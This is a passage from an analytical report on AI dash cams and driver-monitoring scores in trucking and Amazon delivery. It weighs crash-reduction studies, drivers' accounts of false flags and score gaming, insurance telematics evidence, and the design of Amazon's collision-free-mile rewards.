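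Lytx, the recorder's maker, later commissioned Virginia Tech to estimate how many fatal crashes and deaths its system could prevent nationally, according to FleetOwner's *Study says video monitoring systems could save 800 lives annually* (2014). The researchers, Soccolich and Hickman, applied the trial's results to national crash data and estimated that cameras with coaching could prevent 727 fatal truck and bus crashes a year, about a fifth of the total, and save 801 lives.

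The figure of 52.2 percent reappears in Camden and colleagues' 2017 report, a cost-benefit analysis by Virginia Tech for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. An advisory panel of six, including a technology vendor, recommended assuming that cameras prevent between 20 and 52.2 percent of the crashes in which the truck driver made an error. There were 121,154 such crashes a year, so the upper estimate was:

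121,154 × 0.522 = about 63,243 crashes prevented a year

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety then told the public that cameras on all large trucks could prevent as many as 63,000 crashes, 17,733 injuries and 293 deaths a year. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also cites the analysis in a guide that lists video monitoring among the few technologies with independent evaluations.

None of this work tested whether crashes fall as much as events do. Camden and colleagues say they found two "empirical studies that evaluated crash reductions", but they describe one as counting events and the other as modelling crashes from the first one's results. The lower rate of 20 percent isn't a fully independent check, because the panel drew on the same two studies, along with carriers' own estimates. The limitations in the report's summary include that cameras may work differently for crashes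 of different severity, but not that events may fall more than crashes do.

Cai and colleagues found 8.4 percent more crashes for each extra event per 10,000 miles, which suggests how large that difference could be. If that link were entirely causal, a driver who went from two events per 10,000 miles to one would halve their events but have only about 8 percent fewer crashes. For events and crashes both to fall by 52.2 percent, a driver would need to start at about 17.5 events per 10,000 miles and eliminate about nine. This is only a rough guide because their alerts differ from DriveCam's events, but it shows that assuming events and crashes fall by the same percentage is a strong assumption.

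The estimates have other problems. The 2014 study estimated that cameras would prevent 727 fatal crashes a year, but Camden and colleagues selected crashes by the same criteria and found only 511 a year that cameras could prevent even if they worked perfectly. Differences in the years covered and the treatment of buses may explain part of the gap. Seat belts may too, since the vendor told Heavy Duty Trucking that some of those killed could be unbelted truck drivers in crashes that weren't their fault. In the 2017 report, the paragraph introducing the table of prevented crashes gives figures that add up to about 6,400 at most instead of 63,243. Those figures match the foundation's estimate for lane-departure warnings, so the text was probably left over from a companion report.

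Camden and colleagues estimate that, with average equipment costs on all trucks, the benefits of cameras would be 4.51 times the costs if they prevented 52.2 percent of these crashes, and 1.73 times if they prevented 20 percent. The benefits rise in proportion to the crashes prevented, so cameras would cover their costs even if they prevented only about 12 percent. The trial's event counts don't show whether cameras prevent that many crashes.

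### Independent evidence on AI dash cams

None of these studies gives an independent estimate of how AI dash cams affect crashes or injuries. The closest ones use camera companies' records to study other equipment. The Insurance Institute's study used data from the camera company SmartDrive on about 2,000 crashes over more than 2 billion miles. *Empirical Study Found Trucks with Lane Departure Warning Technology Had 21 Percent* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2024) describes a similar analysis of 117 fleets, in which trucks with lane-departure warnings had a 21 percent lower crash rate. Both studies drew their data from trucks with onboard monitoring, so they can't measure the effect of the monitoring.

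In *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (2026), Hazarika, Scott and colleagues studied monitoring more directly by interviewing 25 managers and following up with drivers. They found that video can make coaching more constructive because the driver and manager can both see what happened, but that drivers can become numb to frequent alerts or rely on the system too much. The interviews help explain why the same camera might work well in one fleet and badly in another, but they don't measure crashes.

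The logging study suggests a practical way to do that. Federal records already list serious truck crashes by carrier, regardless of which cameras the carrier uses. Researchers would also need the mileage and camera installation date for each fleet, including fleets that later cancelled. The vendors have much of that information.

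## Drivers' accounts: false flags, gaming and pressure at work

Crash records can show whether a fleet became safer after it installed cameras, but not what the drivers did differently. Evidence on that comes from drivers' own accounts, leaked documents, court testimony and surveys, much of it about Amazon's delivery vans. According to Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), about 2,000 small companies employed 115,000 drivers to deliver Amazon's packages in the US. Amazon graded both the drivers and the companies every week.

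### The scorecard in 2021

The companies that Amazon calls delivery service partners employ the drivers, while Amazon plans the routes and sets the standards. In 2021, Amazon used two systems to collect data on how safely people drove.

The older one was Mentor, a phone app made by eDriving. Vice's *Amazon Drivers Are Instructed to Drive Recklessly to Meet Delivery Quotas* explains that the app used the phone's sensors to track acceleration, braking, cornering, speeding and phone use, and gave each driver a score from 100 to 850. A delivery company could earn certain bonuses only if its drivers averaged above 800. eDriving's chief executive listed his own score, 766, in his email signature.

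The newer system was a Netradyne camera whose four lenses film the road, the driver and the sides of the van. Amazon announced it in February 2021 and had installed it in more than half of its delivery fleet by September. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that managers see only the clips that the camera's software selects, not a live feed.

An internal Amazon document that Vice obtained gave "safety and compliance" 40 percent of a delivery company's grade. This part combined the Mentor score, the rates of speeding and driving unbelted, and three other measures:

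| Measure | What counted as an event | Typical level for a "fantastic" score |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less | 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Not fully stopping at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn, or running a red light (counted as 10 events) | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

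The scorecard also measured how many packages each driver delivered per hour and how accurately, according to *A Day in the Life of an Amazon Delivery Agent* (Rondini, 2021).

One owner told Vice that Amazon paid delivery companies with a "fantastic" score an extra 15 cents a package. For a company running 20 vans five days a week, each carrying 250 packages a day, that would be worth $3,750 a week. An owner in Washington State gave a lower figure, saying the cameras cost delivery companies hundreds of dollars a week. The vans' bonus depended on recorded events, whereas Amazon pays its freight carriers a bonus for collision-free miles.

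The limits left little room for camera errors. Five following-distance events in 100 ten-hour trips is one per 200 hours of work. A camera that wrongly flagged a driver for tailgating once in 200 hours would use up the whole allowance, even if nobody tailgated. The published track tests didn't measure wrong flags per hour, so they can't show whether any camera makes fewer errors than that.

Some owners passed the pressure on to their drivers. In messages that a driver posted online, one owner wrote that seat-belt violations had cost the company several thousand dollars and that anyone with a single Netradyne event would lose their incentive pay. Under that rule, a careful driver would lose the pay over one false flag.

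### The flags that drivers disputed

Six drivers in five states and the owner in Washington told Vice that the cameras regularly penalised them for safe driving. Some of their examples are false positives. The camera sometimes mistook a yield sign for a stop sign, and a few times it flagged a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. A driver in Buffalo said Mentor recorded phone distraction when she had never touched the phone.

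Other errors came from missing context. A Los Angeles driver said the camera told him to keep a safe distance whenever another car cut in ahead of him. A former driver in Alabama got distraction flags for turning to check the mirrors before changing lanes. Drivers also got flags for stopping past a stop sign, where they could see around a bush or tree.

The complaint about cut-ins is credible, because Netradyne's score penalised drivers for them until the company revised it. But according to confidential Amazon documents seen by The Information, a technology news site, tailgating counted as a violation only if it lasted at least 10 seconds, which would usually give a driver time to drop back. Some of the warnings that upset the Los Angeles driver may therefore never have lowered his score, although he believed they did.

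He also said he had tried to contest events without success. Four drivers and the Washington owner told Vice that delivery companies usually couldn't get wrong flags overturned. Amazon said its employees manually review every appealed event. Both statements could be true if few complaints reached those employees. A driver in Oklahoma said his company wouldn't take up a complaint without clear evidence, and one in Texas said his company had asked Amazon for the images behind his flags and got no reply. The Washington owner considered appeals futile because there were so many events to review and so little chance of overturning one. A low number of appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the flags were right.

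Similar complaints continued after 2021. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) describes a video by a driver, Amber Girts, who said that drinking coffee or touching the van's central console counted as distraction. She also said that the camera had mistaken a colleague's beard-scratching for a phone call, and that the flag was disputed. Drinking coffee while driving is legal but takes a hand off the wheel, so that flag is not clearly an error, and the disagreement is about what should count as distraction.

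Eidelson (2026) interviewed a dozen drivers in three states for *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. Drivers reported being flagged for yawning, for drinking water, and for not wearing a seat belt when their breasts hid it from the camera. If the seat belt complaint is accurate, the camera makes more mistakes with some body shapes than with others. The Virginia Tech benchmark couldn't have detected this because it used one male driver. Amazon replied that drivers and delivery companies can dispute any event they consider inaccurate.

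### Checking Amazon's 48 percent

Amazon told Vice that accidents had fallen 48 percent since it installed the cameras. It also said that stop-sign and signal violations had fallen 77 percent, distracted driving 75 percent, driving without a seat belt 60 percent and following-distance events 50 percent. In 2023 it told Royle that the collision rate across its network had fallen 35 percent. Even that smaller reduction would be a large benefit to drivers and everyone else on the road, and would outweigh a good deal of annoyance.

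ExtremeTech's *AI Is Penalizing Amazon Delivery Drivers for Errors They Aren't Making* (2021) identifies the basic problem, which is that nobody outside Amazon knows how it gathered the earlier data. To check the accident figure, a researcher would need at least the following:

- The number of accidents and miles driven at each depot before and after the cameras arrived, with the same definition of an accident throughout.
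- The date when each depot got its cameras, and how Amazon chose which depots went first.
- The same figures for depots that were still waiting.

Amazon probably has most of this. It installed the cameras in stages, so depots still waiting for them could have served as a comparison group. If accidents fell 48 percent at depots with cameras, from 10 to 5.2 per million miles, but also fell from 10 to 7 at the waiting depots, perhaps because of better routes or quieter months, the cameras would account for a fall of only about 26 percent. A fleet this large, unlike those in the field trials, would have enough accidents for chance to matter little.

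Turnover also complicates comparisons between one year and the next, because many of the workers would be different people. Schneider, Weil and colleagues (2025) report in *Amazon Drives Low Wages* that 46 percent of the Amazon delivery workers they surveyed had been in the job for less than a year. If delivery companies dropped drivers with low scores, the accident rate could fall even if no individual drove better, though the public would still benefit.

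The 77 percent fall in violations is harder to check because the cameras meant to change drivers' behaviour also measure it. Drivers may have started to stop fully. They may also have learned where to stop for the camera to count it, Netradyne may have corrected its mistakes about yield signs, or more drivers may have covered the lens. To separate these explanations, Amazon could record the same junctions before and after switching on the alerts, and have reviewers judge the clips without knowing which period they came from. Even a real fall in violations wouldn't show that crashes fell. In the FAST DASH trial, speeding violations halved with no clear drop in conflicts.

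The American Transportation Research Institute has been collecting before-and-after data from trucking fleets, which may provide a broader check. But according to Truck Driver News' *ATRI Launches New Driver-Facing Cameras Study, Seeks Fleet Data* (2026), the institute recruited only carriers that had put driver-facing cameras in their whole fleets, so it will need an outside comparison to rule out wider trends as the cause of any change.

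### What later records add

The best documents since 2021 come from a labour dispute. Johnathon Ervin ran a delivery company in Palmdale, California, until Amazon ended his contract in 2023. His drivers had joined a union, and the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, argued that Amazon was their joint employer. Eidelson obtained thousands of pages of company records from the case through freedom-of-information requests.

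The records show that Amazon ranked drivers by performance and gave each owner a leaderboard of their own staff. Its systems also used yellow, orange and red to mark areas where a driver had spent too long. Ervin testified that Amazon paid him less per package if it rated his company "fantastic" instead of "fantastic-plus". In February 2023, Amazon told him it would cut his rate because fewer than 95 percent of his staff had followed the uniform rules in recent weeks. Owners therefore had to divide their limited time between safe driving, fast delivery and compliance with the uniform rules.

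The current scorecard seems to have kept the main safety categories from 2021. LMDmax, a vendor that advises delivery companies, tells them to track seat-belt violations, speeding, distraction, following distance, and sign and signal violations. It says improving safety is usually the fastest way to move from "Great" to "Fantastic Plus". It also warns that late dispatches make drivers rush, which leads to more safety events. The weights and payments have become public mainly through leaks and testimony, so the figures of 40 percent and 15 cents may be out of date.

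Ervin also describes a risk that none of these categories would capture. During a severe storm in early 2023, he sent an Amazon manager videos of snowy, closed roads. He says the manager insisted that his drivers try to deliver anyway. A driver who drove slowly, wore a seat belt and watched the road could have earned a perfect safety score that day, although the safest choice was to stay at home. Amazon told Eidelson that it monitors the weather around the clock and sets a clear plan for adjusting deliveries.

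Ervin is suing Amazon, which denies his allegations and says it ended his contract over repeated safety violations, including vans with faulty brakes. The labour case won't determine who is right. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer* reports that a judge approved a settlement without ruling on the testimony. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, and the union is trying to appeal the settlement. Amazon's own documents describe the leaderboards and rankings, so the evidence for those is stronger than for Ervin's account of what managers told him.

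### Why speed and the score conflict

Most things that lower a driver's score also save time. Shameka Brown, a driver who told Rondini she enjoyed the job, delivered 300 to 330 packages a day to about 180 places. After 20 minutes of loading, a ten-hour shift leaves just over three minutes for each place, including driving and any breaks. Drivers told Eidelson that on some days they had an average of two minutes per stop. If fastening the seat belt and stopping fully at signs adds five seconds for each of 180 places, the route takes 15 minutes longer.

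Pay can sharpen the conflict. Drivers like Brown got ten hours' pay even if they finished early. At $19 an hour, the average that Schneider and colleagues found for Amazon's delivery workers, a driver who finished in eight hours would get $190, or effectively $23.75 an hour. But Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Ups Surveillance of Contract Drivers*, citing CNBC, says that drivers with low Mentor scores could be paid only for the hours they drove, which would reduce that day's pay to $152. Drivers therefore gain most by rushing without lowering their scores, which they can do by signing out of the app.

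Amazon denies that its targets force drivers to rush. In 2021 it told Vice that more than 90 percent of drivers finished ahead of schedule while following all safety procedures. It told Eidelson that there are no fixed quotas and that drivers finish the vast majority of routes on time or early. Drivers can also finish early by rushing, so early finishes are weak evidence that the routes are easy. If Amazon judged compliance from Mentor's data, a driver who signed out of the app at lunch and sped all afternoon would have counted among the 90 percent.

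Survey data suggest that Amazon's drivers get unusually frequent reminders about speed. Schneider and colleagues surveyed 279 delivery workers at Amazon, 1,659 at UPS and 1,359 at FedEx between 2020 and 2024. About 60 percent of the Amazon workers had a leaderboard at work, twice the share at FedEx, and a similar share got feedback on their speed from a device at least once a week. Three-quarters of the Amazon workers said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work a great deal, compared with 60 percent of UPS drivers and 55 percent of FedEx drivers.

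The researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram adverts, so the sample isn't random. Even a random sample of 279 could easily be off by 6 percentage points, but the gap between Amazon and FedEx is too large for sampling error alone to explain. Some of the Amazon group were independent contractors who used their own cars. One of the researchers, David Weil, is a public critic of Amazon's contracting model. The survey can't link the reported pressure to unsafe driving, because its questions about technology covered speed and monitoring but not safety scores.

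UNI Global Union's *Life in the Amazon Panopticon*, a survey of more than 2,000 self-identified Amazon workers in eight countries, found that most considered the monitoring of their performance excessive. It provides less evidence about drivers, who made up no more than about 250 of the respondents. The union federation also recruited partly through worker organisations, whose members may be more critical than average.

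Other industries also combine speed and safety targets. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig workers in India, describes platforms that judge workers on travel efficiency and complaints about delays, while ride-hailing platforms also use GPS to check that drivers obey the speed limit. Automated systems can end a person's work after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal. One interviewee said platforms sometimes deactivate workers without explanation.

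Long-distance truckers face a similar conflict. Levy's *Data Driven* draws on fieldwork at trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars to describe how electronic logging devices changed their work. According to Reboot's *Data Driven ft. Karen Levy*, she argues that strict digital timekeeping took away drivers' freedom to rest or slow down on a difficult stretch of road.

Levy also notes that deaths in large-truck crashes reached a thirty-year high in the first year of enforcement, while overall road deaths fell. One year's national total can't establish the cause, since it also depends on how much freight was moving. But her account fits Scott and colleagues' explanation that drivers rush to make up lost time.

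### Truckers who value the cameras

Truckers' opinions of cameras depend heavily on which way the camera points. American Transportation Research Institute's *ATRI Research* reports that 650 drivers gave the driver-facing cameras they worked with an average rating of 2.24 out of 10. Drivers with road-facing cameras rated those 8.19, according to TTNews' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* (2023). Most of these drivers don't seem to object to video itself. One driver in the survey pointed out that a road-facing camera can prove the other vehicle ran the light, while a driver-facing one may show that the trucker was taking a drink when it happened.

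Video often clears drivers. Legal and insurance experts told the institute that driver-facing footage, when available, cleared the driver in 52 percent of insurance claims and 49 percent of lawsuits. Road-facing footage did so 63 percent of the time and supported a finding of negligence 36 percent of the time, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *How Driver-Facing Cameras Can Help or Hinder Legal Cases and Insurance Claims*. These figures are the experts' estimates from their own cases, so they don't cover crashes that never led to a claim.

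Wendt (2023), in *Research*, reports that truckers had a more positive opinion of driver-facing cameras if they had been in a lawsuit that used the footage. Being cleared by video would improve a driver's opinion, but selection may explain part of the difference, because drivers who were blamed partly because of the footage are less likely to still be driving and answering surveys. Selection may also help explain Leslie's finding that approval rises with use, since the people who most dislike the cameras may quit.

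How a company uses the footage matters too. Approval was 87 percent higher at carriers that used it for coaching, training and improving their safety programmes than at carriers that did none of these. But approval was very low to begin with, and an 87 percent increase on the overall average of 2.24 out of 10 would bring it to only about 4.2.

Drivers gave the cameras their lowest ratings on privacy. Some said that managers had discussed footage recorded while the drivers were off duty. Women rated the cameras' protection of their privacy 24 percent lower than men did. Some reported voyeurism, comments on their appearance and sexual harassment by employees who reviewed the video. A more accurate camera would not resolve these complaints. About 17 percent of drivers suggested turning the camera off when the truck isn't moving, and many wanted a shutter they could close themselves.

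One driver in the survey said that being watched made them so nervous that it endangered them and others. Monitoring may therefore create a risk that a safety score wouldn't reflect unless the nervousness led to a recorded event. A single comment can't establish whether such nervousness causes crashes, but this driver reported doing nothing wrong and so had little to gain from blaming the camera.

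### What drivers do to keep their scores up

Some drivers respond by driving more safely, and part of the evidence comes from people who also described cheating. A driver in Nashville told Vice that his dispatcher let drivers sign out of Mentor after three or four hours. He said that while the app was on, people drove more slowly, obeyed traffic laws and wore their seat belts. He had no obvious reason to praise the app. His account is consistent with the field trials, where coaching and alerts improved some of the behaviour researchers measured. It is also consistent with Amazon's claims, although it can't confirm the size of the improvements.

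Other responses raise the score but have little effect on safety. Several drivers told Vice that they now stop twice at some junctions, once where the camera checks for a stop and again where they can see. The extra stop takes a few seconds and could surprise someone following too closely, but is otherwise harmless. Girts pulls over to drink her coffee, which takes time and may make her slightly safer. Only a handful of drivers described these habits, but their accounts are easy to believe because they gain nothing by inventing them.

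There is much less evidence of drivers taking risks to protect a score. ExtremeTech suggests that some may avoid wrong flags at stop signs by driving less safely, but gives no example. None of the drivers who complained to Vice about mirror checks said they had stopped checking their mirrors, or had gone through an amber light to avoid a hard-brake event. But drivers may be unwilling to admit such choices, or may not notice making them.

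Disabling and hiding are the best-documented forms of gaming, because some of the evidence is in writing. Drivers in New York, Texas, Michigan, Tennessee and Georgia told Vice that their companies had instructed them to stop Mentor from collecting data partway through a shift. Screenshots support their accounts. A dispatcher near Atlanta told drivers on ten-hour shifts to stay logged in for two hours, "no more no less". One near Detroit wrote that drivers signed out at 11 every morning, and urged a driver in other messages to go faster. The owner of a delivery company near Seattle called the practice unethical and said companies did it to get a perfect score and collect the incentives. Amazon called the behaviour unacceptable.

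Signing out early makes the score misleading because it leaves out the most dangerous part of the day. A driver might brake hard once an hour for four careful hours, sign out, and then brake hard four times an hour for the remaining six. The app would record only 4 of the day's 28 hard brakes, giving a rate of one an hour instead of 2.8. Amazon required drivers to stay logged in for the whole route and knew when they delivered each package, so it could probably have found the missing hours by comparing login and delivery times.

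Some drivers also blocked the cameras. One in Kentucky told Vice that most drivers at his company covered theirs, and that managers neither ordered it nor asked about it. He said the constant alerts were a nuisance and the bad scores were undeserved. His account suggests that wrong flags can weaken a safety system by penalising careful drivers and persuading them to block a camera that might have caught a real mistake. Other drivers, who felt they had no time to find a toilet, told Eidelson that they blocked the camera's view while they urinated in a bottle. Amazon says that drivers can use the toilet as needed and can turn the cameras off during breaks.

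Managers sometimes hid faults in the vans as well. Amazon asked for a daily inspection through an app, but the company that had to report a fault also had to pay for it. Two drivers told Vice that their companies didn't want them to report damage or maintenance problems in the app, because Amazon would take the van off the road and the company would lose a route. When one of them reported a broken turn signal, his manager texted him to keep it out of the app and promised to fix it by morning.

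According to Reboot, Levy warns against assuming that workers' resistance is always good, and these cases show why. A driver who closes a shutter while sleeping protects their privacy at no risk to anyone, but one who signs out to speed endangers others, even if an unreasonable schedule is part of the reason.

These accounts can't show how common each response is. People who talk to reporters are more likely to have a grievance, and Vice invited tips from readers. Others may stay silent for fear of losing their jobs, which would bias the evidence the other way. Drivers also can't always tell whether a flag was wrong, especially if nobody shows them the clip, and they are more likely to remember a few unfair flags than many fair ones.

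Even many interviews wouldn't solve this unless researchers chose the drivers at random. A reporter could find six drivers willing to talk whether 1 percent of the 115,000 drivers covered their cameras in 2021 (1,150 people) or half of them did (57,500). Amazon could narrow the range with data it probably already has, by counting the shifts in which Mentor ran for only part of the route and checking a random sample of camera footage for blocked lenses.

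## Insurance and contract records: what the buyers of scores pay for

Monitoring can save an insurer money without preventing any crashes, so insurers may not want the same thing from a safety score as the public does, even though they pay for crashes.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 trucks that have 100 crashes a year, and each crash costs it $60,000. Monitoring could save it $900,000 a year in any of these ways:

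- Sorting customers: The insurer uses scores to raise prices for 100 risky trucks, which have 20 crashes a year, and to attract 100 safer ones, which have 5. The risky trucks move to a rival. The insurer now pays for 85 crashes, but just as many happen.
- Changing how people drive: Drivers take more care, and 15 fewer crashes happen.
- Settling disputes: The same 100 crashes happen, but video shows that the other driver was to blame for 15 that the insurer would otherwise have paid for.

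*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the standard economic reasons for the first two. Insurers monitor customers to limit adverse selection, in which the riskiest people are the most eager to buy cover, and moral hazard, in which insured people take less care. An insurer couldn't tell from its own bills alone whether its savings came from fewer crashes.

### A car insurer's monitoring program

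The best evidence on how much of the gain comes from safer driving is about private motorists. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) examines a voluntary program at a large US car insurer, using records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and beeped when it recorded something that would count against the driver. The insurer gave an average discount of 4.6 percent for joining, then used the driver's score to adjust the price at renewal. Monitored drivers paid about 7 percent less at renewal, on average, than other drivers. Drivers knew which behaviours counted but not how the insurer turned them into a discount. Rival insurers couldn't see the scores.

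Jin and Vasserman had no claims from before the drivers joined. They therefore compared each driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims after the device was gone, and used customers who never joined to account for general trends. They counted liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly to blame for harming someone else. Their estimates work out roughly like this:

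| Drivers | Liability claims per 10,000 drivers in six months |
|---|---|
| Never joined | 450 |
| Joined, while monitored | 310 |
| Joined, after monitoring ended | 400 |

The monitored drivers had 140 fewer claims than those who never joined. Safer driving while the device was in the car accounts for about 90 of these, or 64 percent. The other 50 are due to the drivers who chose to join being safer even without the device.

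The fall from 400 claims to 310 is about 23 percent. The insurer monitored the average participant for only 142 days of the six months, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the whole period would reduce claims by about 30 percent.

The score also predicted claims after the device was gone. Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average had 29 percent more claims in the next six months. The best-scoring fifth had 60 percent fewer claims than people who never joined, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40 percent more.

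The 30 percent drop is large, and it was measured in claims instead of recorded events, so drivers couldn't have produced it by learning to avoid the sensor. But the study counted claims per period, not per mile, and high mileage lowered the driver's reward, so some drivers may have had fewer crashes while monitored because they drove less. The estimate also applies only to volunteers who finished the program. Of those who started, 27 percent dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Jin and Vasserman caution that people who don't volunteer may be less able to change how they drive. They also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched.

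### Who kept the savings

An insurer that knows a customer is safer than rivals think doesn't have to pass on the whole saving. Jin and Vasserman give the example of a driver who turns out to be 30 percent safer than expected. The insurer can offer a discount much smaller than 30 percent, because no competitor has the data to beat it. Many customers also stayed with their insurer when switching would have saved them money, passing up an average of $284 a year.

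Jin and Vasserman built a model of three Midwestern states to estimate who gained from the program. Averaged over every driver in the market, including those who never joined, drivers gained $11.60 a year and the insurer gained $7.90, while competitors lost $6.20, for a total gain of $13.30. If monitoring had sorted drivers without making any of them safer, the total would have been $4.80.

Drivers also disliked being monitored. The average customer would have needed an expected gain of $93 to accept it, and only about 15 percent of eligible customers completed the program. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the model predicts that if the insurer had set its prices to maximise profit, it would have offered a bigger discount for joining and passed on less of the savings from good scores. The total gain would have risen to about $21 per driver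 because more people would have joined.

### What carries over to fleets

A motorist who drives carefully gets the discount, but in a fleet the company buys the insurance, so a driver who slows down may get none of the saving. A fleet would have to share some of the saving with its drivers, or coach them, to create the incentive that the motorists had.

The motorists could also choose to drive less, but a trucker's mileage depends on the freight, so any part of the 30 percent that came from driving less wouldn't apply to truckers.

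The motorists also had only one trial period, which determined their later prices, and their claims rose when it ended. A fleet can leave its cameras on for years. That could preserve the improvement, or drivers could stop paying attention to the alerts. The study has no evidence on this because the insurer removed the device after a few months.

Safer fleets, like safer motorists, are probably more likely to choose monitoring, because they have more to gain from showing an insurer their data. If monitored fleets differed from others as the motorists did, an insurer could truthfully report that they had 31 percent fewer claims, even though monitoring had reduced their claims by only 23 percent.

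Scores should help an insurer more with a small carrier than with a large one. The owner of a single truck has too few crashes for a claims record to be very informative, whereas a fleet of several hundred trucks has a useful record even without cameras. Jin and Vasserman make the same point about motorists, who file about one liability claim every ten years.

### Prices and disputed claims

US car insurers generally have to file their pricing rules with state regulators and support any new pricing factor with data on losses. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which scores drivers from phone data, describes the process in a report for safety officials on the Governors Highway Safety Association's website. According to the report, filings show that expected losses were 103 percent higher for drivers with the most hard braking than for those with the least, and excessive speeding raised predicted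 losses by 71 percent. The company writes that insurers may cut a safe driver's price by 30 percent or raise a risky driver's by the same amount.

These figures come from a vendor that sells such scores, and they concern personal car insurance. The report also treats regulatory approval as proof that a score is valid. Approval can show that a score correlates with losses, which is all an insurer needs to set a price, but not that coaching drivers to improve their scores would prevent crashes.

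Fleet discounts can be much smaller. Sentry gives a nominal discount for sharing Motive data, which makes sense for an insurer that doesn't yet have a reliable indicator of accident risk. A fleet therefore has to get most of its return from other savings, such as fewer crashes or cheaper disputes.

Video can help with disputes even if it changes nobody's driving. Suppose an insurer has 100 disputed claims and would settle each for $20,000 without video, or $2 million in total. At the rates that the American Transportation Research Institute's experts estimated for road-facing footage, the insurer would pay nothing on 63 claims. If it paid $40,000 on each of the 36 where the footage shows negligence, and $20,000 on the remaining one, the total would fall to $1.46 million.

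The saving depends on how much the video raises payments in the cases where it counts against the driver. If clear footage of a driver on the phone raised the average payment in those 36 cases above $55,000, the insurer would lose money on the video overall. A few very large jury awards could raise the average that far. Insurers may still want the footage because it helps them decide early which cases to settle, but clearing a high share of drivers doesn't guarantee lower costs.

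The driver's interests differ from the insurer's. Footage may save a driver's job or licence by clearing them of fault. If it shows negligence, it can help the insurer settle quickly but end the driver's career. The insurer can also save or lose money without any change in the driver's pay.

### Amazon's reward for freight carriers

Amazon pays the trucking companies that haul its freight a reward for avoiding collisions, separate from the bonus for its delivery vans. According to Amazon, a carrier in its Relay freight program can enrol if it has a dash cam from Motive, Netradyne, Samsara or Verizon Connect. If a carrier has no cameras and chooses Motive or Netradyne, Amazon pays for the hardware, installation and first year's subscription. Motive asks carriers to commit to two years, with a discount in the second, and a carrier that leaves the program may owe Amazon part of the setup cost.

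The rate rises with the number of collision-free miles:

| Miles | Extra pay per mile |
|---|---|
| First 50,000 | 2 cents |
| 50,001 to 200,000 | 3 cents |
| 200,001 to 300,000 | 4 cents |
| 300,001 to 400,000 | 5 cents |

A disqualifying collision resets the count to zero, and the carrier starts again at 2 cents a mile. For a carrier that hauls Amazon freight for 100,000 miles a year, a year without such a collision is worth $2,500, with $1,000 for the first half of the miles and $1,500 for the second.

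The cost of a collision depends on when it happens. These figures assume that Amazon still pays for the miles driven before it:

| Collision after | Paid before | Paid after | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | $200 | $2,200 | $2,400 | $100 |
| 50,000 miles | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| 62,000 miles | $1,360 | $760 | $2,120 | $380 |
| 90,000 miles | $2,200 | $200 | $2,400 | $100 |

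The carrier can lose at most $500, and the average loss is $250 across all possible moments for a disqualifying collision. At the national rate, a carrier driving this far has about a 1 in 28 chance of an injury crash in a year. If only injury crashes counted, the expected loss would be about $9 a year. Even if disqualifying collisions were ten times as common as injury crashes, the expected loss would be about $90 a year.

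The carrier therefore gets almost all of the $2,500 for hauling Amazon's freight with a working camera, and very little for being safer than average. Amazon also requires carriers to keep the in-cab alerts on. If the cameras and alerts prevent crashes, paying carriers to use them could be worthwhile, but the penalty for a collision is too small to give a trucking company much more reason to avoid one than it already has.

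The calculation assumes that the count restarts each year, as Amazon's wording suggests. If it carried over instead, a carrier with 300,000 clean miles would lose more. It would earn $2,500 over its next 100,000 miles instead of $5,000.

Amazon's public description refers to "severe" and "disqualifying" collisions without defining either term or specifying whether fault matters. If fault doesn't matter, a carrier could lose its higher rate because someone ran into one of its parked trucks.

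Companies that earn the reward can still use safety scores to decide which drivers share in it. Amazon paid AKISAA Logistics a bonus for miles driven without collisions. Kenard Hill of AKISAA told Amazon that half of the company's bonus for the quarter went to the drivers with the highest safety scores and the other half went to maintenance, which those scores largely don't measure.

Amazon uses the collision data to investigate collisions and evaluate safety across its freight network. It says it won't use the data to coach or manage individual drivers, and that the data won't affect a carrier's Relay performance score. In a separate presentation of its safety program, Amazon argues for safety technology by citing the AAA Foundation's figure of 63,000 preventable truck crashes, though the figure has a weak basis.

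### Paying for a clean record

Paying for collision-free miles avoids using hard braking as a proxy for crashes, but it gives carriers and drivers a reason to keep collisions out of the records.

Amazon's design makes it harder for a carrier to hide a crash. The camera company reports collisions directly, and Amazon receives a signal that the camera is on, so leaving a crash out of the paperwork isn't enough. The carrier would have to tamper with the camera or hope it misses a low-speed scrape. The carrier in the example has at most $500 at stake, so the reward alone gives it little reason to try.

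A bonus for a period with no reported injuries is easier to defeat, because the record often depends on the injured person reporting the injury. If a depot pays each of its 20 drivers $100 for every month in which nobody reports an injury, a driver who strains their back while unloading costs the group $2,000 by reporting it. If reported injuries then fall from 10 a year to 5, the depot can't tell from the count alone whether it prevented the other five or drivers hid them. Hidden injuries can get worse without treatment, and the depot won't learn what caused them, such as a loading ramp that is too steep.

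A manager could compare the change in minor injuries with the change in serious ones, because drivers can hide a sore back more easily than a broken leg. If reported minor injuries fall by half but serious ones don't change, under-reporting is a likely explanation, although a small depot may have too few serious injuries to show any pattern.

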